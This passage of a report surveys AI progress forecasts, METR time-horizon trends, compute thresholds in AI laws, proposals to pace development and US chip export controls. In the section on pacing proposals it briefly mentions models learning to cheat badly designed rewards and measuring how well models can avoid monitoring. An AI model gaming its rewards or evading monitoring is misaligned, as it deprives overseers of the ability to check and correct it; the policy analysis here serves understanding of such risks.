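growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

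Everything in front of g is constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

The paper uses values of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, which make the constant about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows by 4^0.89, or 3.4-fold, and doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured. If compute growth halved on a logarithmic scale, from fourfold to twofold a year, the horizon would double every 13 to 14 months.

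Whitfill and colleagues tested the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but use nearly the same methods, so A stays constant while C changes. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of data points, and 95% after adjusting for the smaller models having trained on more text for their size.

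This supports the theory, though not strongly. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from scores on other tests, and the line flattened somewhat among the largest models. They also used the slope to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval ran from about twofold to 37-fold.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025, in which compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Under these projections, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone is delayed by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays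 are longer still. For example, the delay to one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

The model leaves out self-sustaining acceleration. Only compute improves methods in its equations, so adding a million AI researchers to a lab would have no effect. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict the forecast to the period before any such acceleration begins. When an appendix adds human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cuts the horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. But the number of human researchers grows slowly, and the appendix does not cover the case where AI systems can do the research and the labour supply could multiply within months.

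### The time-horizon trend in November 2026

A year later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a much steeper trend for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. For compute alone to explain this in the slowdown model, a lab's research compute would have to grow about 13-fold a year, whereas OpenAI's has grown about fourfold.

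The forecast has not failed, because compute growth has not yet slowed. But its derivation depends on the horizon growing at a constant rate when compute does, which is no longer true. The horizon's growth began to speed up well before METR's report. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

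Reinforcement learning is one likely cause of the faster growth in time horizons. Labs had spent little compute on it, so they could increase that spending much faster than their total compute. They can't do so indefinitely. If reinforcement learning takes 10% of a lab's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, it will use all of the lab's training compute in about two and a half years. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026 when the horizon was already growing about tenfold a year, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Progress had not slowed by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027. AI's contribution to research may also have steepened the trend, an effect the slowdown model deliberately excludes.

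Starting from 27 hours also makes a compute slowdown less important for the one-month milestone. A working month is about 167 hours, so only 2.6 more doublings are needed. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach the milestone around September 2027. If the growth rate halved immediately, AI would still reach it in mid-2028, five years before the date in the slowdown forecast.

The measurements behind these dates are imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In METR's January 2026 task set, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

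A long time horizon on software tasks also falls well short of AGI. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

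### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Such AI would meet most definitions of AGI. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

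The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
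| Simulation, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI raises their productivity | Mid-2028 |

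The agreement between these dates gives them less support than it seems to, because most of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic. The earliest date also relies directly on METR's estimate. At METR's low figure for the overall acceleration, 1.3, AI's part would be only about 1.2. The simulation also had to discard the great majority of its runs to match the new evidence. The remaining runs may be the ones with the right settings, but the model may also be wrong in a way that filtering can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

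Only the simulation includes compute as an input. The other four methods extend recent trends and assume that labs will keep getting chips quickly enough to sustain those trends. This assumption is fairly safe for a forecast about 2027, since METR found no evidence of a bottleneck at Anthropic in the following 12 months, and OpenAI's projected compute growth slows only around 2028. It is much less safe for the period afterwards, when a lab with many automated researchers might run short of chips for experiments.

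Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar date by assuming that the speed-up compounds, and calls this a naive extrapolation. These dates are far from the slowdown model's mostly because the calculations make the opposite assumption about whether research can keep accelerating without more compute, which is an open question.

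### Reasons to expect slower progress

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, because small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can move a forecast date a long way. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even in the AI safety community, most people expect the most extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

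Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with clear answers exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows much shorter time horizons. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

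By these figures, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's research was a little over two hours in October, less than a tenth of the 27 hours METR measured. Fitting a standard success curve to the two groups of tasks gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March, so it doubled roughly every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. Naam's strongest evidence is that OpenAI's horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. The same curve supports this, with the 80% horizon rising only from about 13 minutes to 16, but these estimates are extrapolated to much shorter tasks than the published groups contain.

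Part of the gap between OpenAI's figures and METR's may come from how they measure task length. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code might need two hours for a job that takes an outsider a day. Even so, OpenAI's figures are probably the better guide to when a lab will hand its research over to AI, because the AI would have to do the lab's actual work.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If labour and compute have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, losing 30% of compute slows research by about 16%, and losing 40% of staff slows it by about 23%. The answers therefore imply that the agents made research 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, well below the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived for Anthropic. Answers to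 hypothetical questions are weak evidence, and the two companies may differ, but this survey asked people to weigh AI against resources they know well.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that many recent gains came from adding tools such as code interpreters and checking software to the models, and that these tools work best for coding. On this view, another trillion dollars of chips might not extend the trend. But if tools produced those gains, a shortage of chips would also do less to stop further gains.

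### How earlier predictions of limits turned out

In January 2022, CSET's *AI and Compute*, by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, examined how much longer computing power could drive AI progress. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in record-breaking training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser calculated that if this continued, the largest run would cost as much as US GDP by about 2026. They concluded that the trend was unsustainable and that the next decade of progress could not rely only on adding compute.

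The report correctly predicted when training compute would stop growing at its earlier rate. At that rate, starting from GPT-3, the largest training run would have used around 10^30 FLOP by late 2026. The largest known run used about 5 × 10^26, roughly 2,000 times less. But training compute still grew quickly, spending rose far beyond what labs paid in 2022, and methods kept improving. AI improved faster than most people expected, and it would have been badly wrong to conclude from the report that compute would soon stop mattering.

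In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading labs were getting smaller gains from larger models. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, reportedly improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some commentators concluded that scaling had reached its limits.

OpenAI has since released figures that largely support the reports about its pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the company's measurements of how well its raw models predict text. The scores differ little between GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, but improve considerably from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that this pattern may result from how OpenAI made the measurements, and the company admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

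If the figures are right, pre-training at OpenAI stalled for more than two years while the time horizons METR measures grew faster than ever. OpenAI worked around the stall with reinforcement learning and reasoning models. The reporters had described a real problem with one method, which the commentators mistook for a limit on AI.

Forecasts that good training text would run out by 2024 were wrong for a similar reason. They underestimated how much usable text developers would find. But one successful workaround doesn't guarantee another, and reinforcement learning was already available when pre-training stalled.

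### Forecasts of AGI that came too early

Forecasts of AGI have also been wrong about when it would arrive. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The fastest supercomputer of 1985, the Cray-2, could perform about 1.9 billion operations a second, so it would have taken more than a million years to train GPT-3. Simon had other methods in mind, and nobody knows the minimum compute AGI would need. But a forecaster who had considered how much computing power it might take to match a brain would have had good reason to expect a much longer wait.

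Compute explains recent misses less well. In April 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human in 2025, and otherwise within two years. No such system appeared by either date, although Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, the product of the largest known training run, in July 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 if labs greatly expanded reinforcement learning. The labs did expand it, but time horizons did not jump suddenly, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months after that date.

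*AI 2027* allows a more detailed check because it contained many measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised the estimate to 75%. At the 65% pace, the rapid acceleration that the scenario placed in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI itself, they expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further.

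Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median for AGI as 2027 in January 2025, 2028 in February and the end of 2029 by August. In December 2025 the group's new model forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. The dates then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update returned to 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

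These milestones differ, so their dates are only roughly comparable. But Kokotajlo's expectations shifted about three years later and then earlier again within two years, while the leading labs' compute grew rapidly. Changing views about chip supply can explain little of this movement. The forecasts moved mainly because of new evidence about how much ability labs were getting from their compute and how much of their research AI could do.

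## Using training compute to decide which AI to regulate or slow

If AI could improve as fast as the latest forecasts suggest, governments need to know which models to examine, preferably before developers build them. Several laws use a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. The scarcity of chips makes this practical. A developer has to reserve thousands of chips for a large training run, so it can estimate the number of operations in advance, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Large runs also cost so much that the rules affect few organisations.

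*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a widely used data-centre chip that performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching 10^25 operations in a year would take 1,000 chips, and reaching 10^26 would take 10,000. Newer chips are several times faster, but a professor with four of them still couldn't reach either threshold in a practical amount of time.

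### The laws and their duties

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; companies with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
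| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, but a company can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. California's definition is more rigid. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" however capable it is, although a state agency must recommend updates each year from 2027. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is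 trivial for a company that spends billions on compute every quarter.

The US federal government also used 10^26 operations as a threshold in a 2023 executive order, which required developers to report large training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The argument over a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend training compute thresholds as a way to choose which models to examine more closely. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, which can do more harm if someone misuses them or they malfunction. Tests of a model's abilities would track risk better, but they are harder to carry out and come later. A cloud provider can also confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing how the customer's model works. Under their proposal, a company that crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator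 and test its model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies that no government had justified setting a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than any other number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so regulators cannot know where to set the threshold. Hooker adds that larger models produce more toxic text and leak more private data, but that these harms also occur in models far below the thresholds. When Hooker wrote, no model in public use had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

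Hooker's strongest evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which came out seven months earlier and had 22 times as many parameters. The gap in compute was smaller, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, Llama 3 8B still took only about a fifth of the compute, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP compared with about 4 × 10^24 for Falcon.

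This is a serious problem for a law that treats every model below the compute threshold as safe. It matters less for a filter, which can flag some harmless models as long as it rarely misses a dangerous one. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure of risk and that regulators should update their thresholds.

Their advice that regulators count only pre-training compute is now outdated. They gave it because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that DeepSeek later used reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, with only a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The EU and California do count post-training compute, but simply adding it to pre-training compute treats every operation as equally useful, so a modest total can hide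 a large gain in ability.

Distillation causes a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. If a regulator counts only the small model's training run, it misses the compute that produced most of the model's ability.

### Kaplan's disclosure about Claude

In December 2026, Kaplan said that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train. These include some that set new performance records. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that he credited rapid progress in algorithms and considered training compute no longer a sufficient guide to a model's abilities. The compute figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

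Most of these models therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, even though some were among the best in the world. The law probably still covers Anthropic. As one participant in the forum discussion noted, "most" means that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. A company that trains even one such model is a frontier developer and needs a safety framework, but it has to publish a report at release only for models above the threshold.

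The EU threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of the other models, though Kaplan did not publish exact figures. The disclosure weakens the case for using 10^26 operations to select individual models. The case for using compute to select companies is less affected, since Anthropic still spends more on compute than almost anyone. Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations as one way to avoid arguments over which operations to count.

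### How long a fixed threshold keeps its meaning

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, near the middle of the range in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 15 months. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would take only 10^25 by March 2028, and after that a new model could have it without reaching even the EU threshold.

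EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, it improves 216-fold in three years, so a model trained just below the threshold in December 2026 could match one that would have taken about 2 × 10^27 FLOP with 2023 methods, roughly 100 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, the equivalent is about 13 times GPT-4's compute. Small runs may also have gained less than large ones, but on any of these estimates the threshold now corresponds to a very different level of capability from the one legislators had in mind.

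To keep the threshold at the same level of ability, the EU would have to lower it to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 that the Commission's guidance uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. The strictest rules would then apply to start-ups and universities, which compute thresholds were supposed to spare. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, projected that the cost of training a model of given ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. If efficiency improved sixfold and chips delivered 30% more computing power per dollar each year, the same fall would take less than three and a half years.

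Leaving the threshold unchanged creates a different problem, because the number of models above it keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% intervals). It also forecasts that more models will cross each threshold every year than the year before. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the 10^26 forecast may be too high, since a leading lab can now make competitive models with less compute.

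Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would apply to every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, few enough for a regulator to examine properly. Hooker similarly proposed a threshold set at a percentile of the models released each year, along with a risk index that combines several measures.

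A moving threshold would suit a regulator that mainly worries about unfamiliar abilities, but it would not work for a danger that stays the same as technology improves. If a model released in 2026 could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a model with the same ability would be just as dangerous in 2029, when its training run would be far too small to attract attention. Heim and Koessler, on the other hand, say regulators should raise a threshold when experience shows that the models it covers are fairly harmless. A regulator has to know which abilities are dangerous before it can decide which way to move the threshold, and it cannot learn that from training compute.

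### Compute spent after training

Even an accurate count of training compute leaves out the compute used to run a model, which also affects what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated cyberattacks. Allowing 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off and required no extra skill from the person running the model.

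Newer models also did better with the same number of tokens. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Training and run-time compute both contributed to performance, but the laws count only training compute.

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes why this gap may widen. Earlier reasoning models improved with more run-time compute only up to the largest amount they had used on a task during training, but some newer models keep improving well beyond it. A safety test on a modest budget could therefore miss abilities that appear when a customer spends 50 times as much, and the developer may never have seen them either.

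Adding run-time compute to a threshold would not help much. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter in use, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to produce 100 million tokens. That is two-millionths of the EU training threshold, and millions of ordinary customers together use far more. Evaluators could instead test each model at several run-time compute budgets and estimate its abilities at larger ones. This would make evaluations more expensive, and the estimates would be least reliable for models that improve as Tillman describes.

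Epoch AI notes that the same model can do much more when a company connects it to tools such as a code editor or web search, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. An assessment made before release may therefore go out of date even if no one retrains the model.

### Proposals to slow development

Thresholds determine which models get attention, but in 2026 people in the AI industry began to ask for ways to slow development itself. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

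Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined possible legislation on 30 November. He still considers a general pause unworkable and undesirable, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). The plan would require risk assessments even for models a company does not release, audits by the government or licensed organisations, and independent evaluators who work inside the labs with roughly the same access as employees. A regulator could block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability if the safety evidence was inadequate, even if nobody had identified an immediate danger.

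The plan would also make a lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Regulators could extend the wait considerably. The wait is meant to prevent models from building their successors without human understanding or involvement.

The wait would delay AI progress by less than its full length, because the lab could keep using its previous model. If the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one does, the lab loses 15 days of progress over a 90-day wait. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the lab loses 45 days. The rule would therefore have little effect while each new model speeds up research only slightly, and a much larger effect during a rapid acceleration, when regulators would most want extra time.

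Anthropic has voluntarily postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January to improve security and alignment, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, so CEO Dario Amodei expects to recover part of the lost time. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

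OpenAI proposed using pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers would agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would also account for better pretraining methods, which lower loss even when compute stays the same. This matters now that methods are improving quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

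Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so ranking models by loss puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 ahead of the more capable o3. Labs also measure loss on different texts, so their figures are not directly comparable. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness but warned that a limit covering only pre-training could push labs towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well the models can avoid monitoring and how much AI research they do.

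### Objections to Amodei's plan

In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the software blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has slowed down, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt from the 14-day wait. The blog notes that Amodei published the plan eleven days after the company's stock-market debut. These are good reasons not to rely on voluntary promises, but they also support the parts of the plan that would put independent evaluators inside the labs.

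Other critics think the plan does not go far enough. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example encourages rivals both to adopt better safety practices and to race towards superintelligence. If even the best practices in the industry are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the improvement in safety practices does not make up for the harm of encouraging the race.

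The most common political objection is that China would catch up. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not follow American ones. Chinese labs learn from American models and published methods, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. The article concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

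This depends on how much Chinese labs rely on following, which is hard to measure from outside. A long slowdown would also give them time to develop more methods of their own. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that people in Washington said a larger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how large it had to be. Without a figure, they can postpone a slowdown indefinitely by arguing that the US should get further ahead first.

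### How governments could check compliance

Limits on large training runs are the easiest to check, because the runs need many chips, a lot of electricity and buildings that satellites can photograph. Governments could compare records of chip sales, power use and cloud contracts with what companies report, and send inspectors where the two don't match. An international agreement would also need rules for inspecting sites without exposing trade secrets.

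How much inspectors must monitor depends on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. A 10^26 FLOP training run completed in 100 days needs around 30,000 H100 chips and 50 megawatts of power. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, training an equally capable model would take about 5,000 chips a year later and about 800 the year after that. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary data centres as well as giant ones.

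The forum user backslashN sees this as bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One of them, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments were monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models take less compute than Plan A's designers thought, that assumption fails sooner. Another user replied that the most dangerous abilities may still need more than 10^26 FLOP, in which case monitoring would remain useful for longer.

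Limits on research are harder to enforce, since an experiment on a few hundred chips looks much like other computing work from outside. Inspectors would need access to the labs to find out which projects were using the chips. Anthropic has published a breakdown of its research compute for one week in July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). An evaluator would need such figures continuously and would have to check how the company had classified each project. METR's staff at Anthropic already have access comparable to that of employees, so this kind of supervision is possible when a company cooperates, but nobody has yet shown that it would work between rival governments.

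### How much depends on research needing compute

Limits on compute can slow AI progress in two ways, by keeping training runs small and by restricting experiments. If training compute, which has been growing fourfold a year, stopped growing while efficiency still improved sixfold a year, the progress that used to take a year would take about 21 months. To slow progress further, governments would have to restrict the research that improves efficiency.

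In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that restrictions on research compute would be effective. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's direct share below half, reasoning that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

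Under that formula, halving research compute would slow progress by 27%, and halving the pace of progress would require cutting compute by almost 80%. A 1.8-fold increase in research labour would offset the halving of compute, and AI could supply that much labour quickly.

The limit would work better if labour and compute are complements. Suppose AI has multiplied research labour a hundredfold and the two inputs have equal weights. Halving compute would then slow progress by 46% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, but by only 29% if it is 1. But if experiments need that much compute, scarce chips would already restrain an acceleration. If research needs little compute, an acceleration is more likely and limits on chips do less to stop it. Governments would then have to control how labs use AI in their research, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would.

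## Who gets computing power: export controls, public programmes and safety research

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, a large-scale attempt to slow AI development by making compute scarce. Four years later, the best Chinese models are about half a year behind the best American ones. People disagree about whether the controls failed to hold China back or stopped it from catching up.

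### The chip rules since 2022

AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) and Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* cover most of the main changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | US companies need licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | The rules extend to weaker chips, including ones Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first limits |
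| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory comes under the controls |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces a worldwide licence requirement, which the Trump administration drops in May before it takes effect |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs licences for the H20, a weakened chip made for China. Washington relents in July, but Beijing reportedly tells companies not to buy it |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | President Trump allows sales of the stronger H200, case by case, with the US government taking 25% |
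| November 2026 | Licensing extends to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and to chip shipments to five more countries |

The rules had large gaps. For about a year after October 2022, Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips. After May 2025, Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

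The November 2026 rule closes most of the rental route. A data centre now comes under licensing if it gives Chinese companies access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, so nobody could train a frontier model quickly within that limit. A company could still rent several small, unconnected clusters for experiments.

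The rule exempts compute used only to recommend videos or products. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* says that the operator of the two largest Malaysian sites probably gets 69% of its revenue from ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also trains advanced models. To apply the exemption, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were used for.

Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that the United States had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026. In December 2025, one of them visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company had sent the servers to China, and staff showed the officer dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones.

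### Where China's compute comes from

The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that China had computing power equivalent to 4.6 million H100s, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Mint reports that the think tank estimates about 24% of China's compute comes from rented foreign chips and 22% from smuggled ones. The rest comes from legal imports and Chinese-made chips.

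Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia is expected to ship. Many of Huawei's chips contain foreign parts that it stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years, and Epoch expects these parts to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

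Legal sales could add a similar amount. From December 2025 to May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters. If all of them were H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s, they would match Huawei's output for the year. But approved chips may never arrive. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that Chinese officials told some companies they could buy H200s only in special circumstances.

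Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined two methods to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. The first method started with indictments and news investigations, which covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling had come to light, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each one sold.

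Estimates of China's total computing power are also uncertain. In spring 2026, two ChinaTalk analysts working separately reached similar figures of about 2.7 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One counted chips, and the other counted what Chinese companies used them for. The second analyst estimated that these uses required only about 558,000 chips, and assumed that 20% of the country's chips were working at any time. If the true share were 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million, so the two estimates may agree by chance.

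### DeepSeek and the shortage of chips

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a Chinese company doing well with limited hardware. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s in about two months, at a stated cost of $5.6 million, which covers only the rental value of the chips during the final training run. If final runs took between 10% and 23% of DeepSeek's research compute, as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the research behind V3 would have used $24 million to $56 million of compute.

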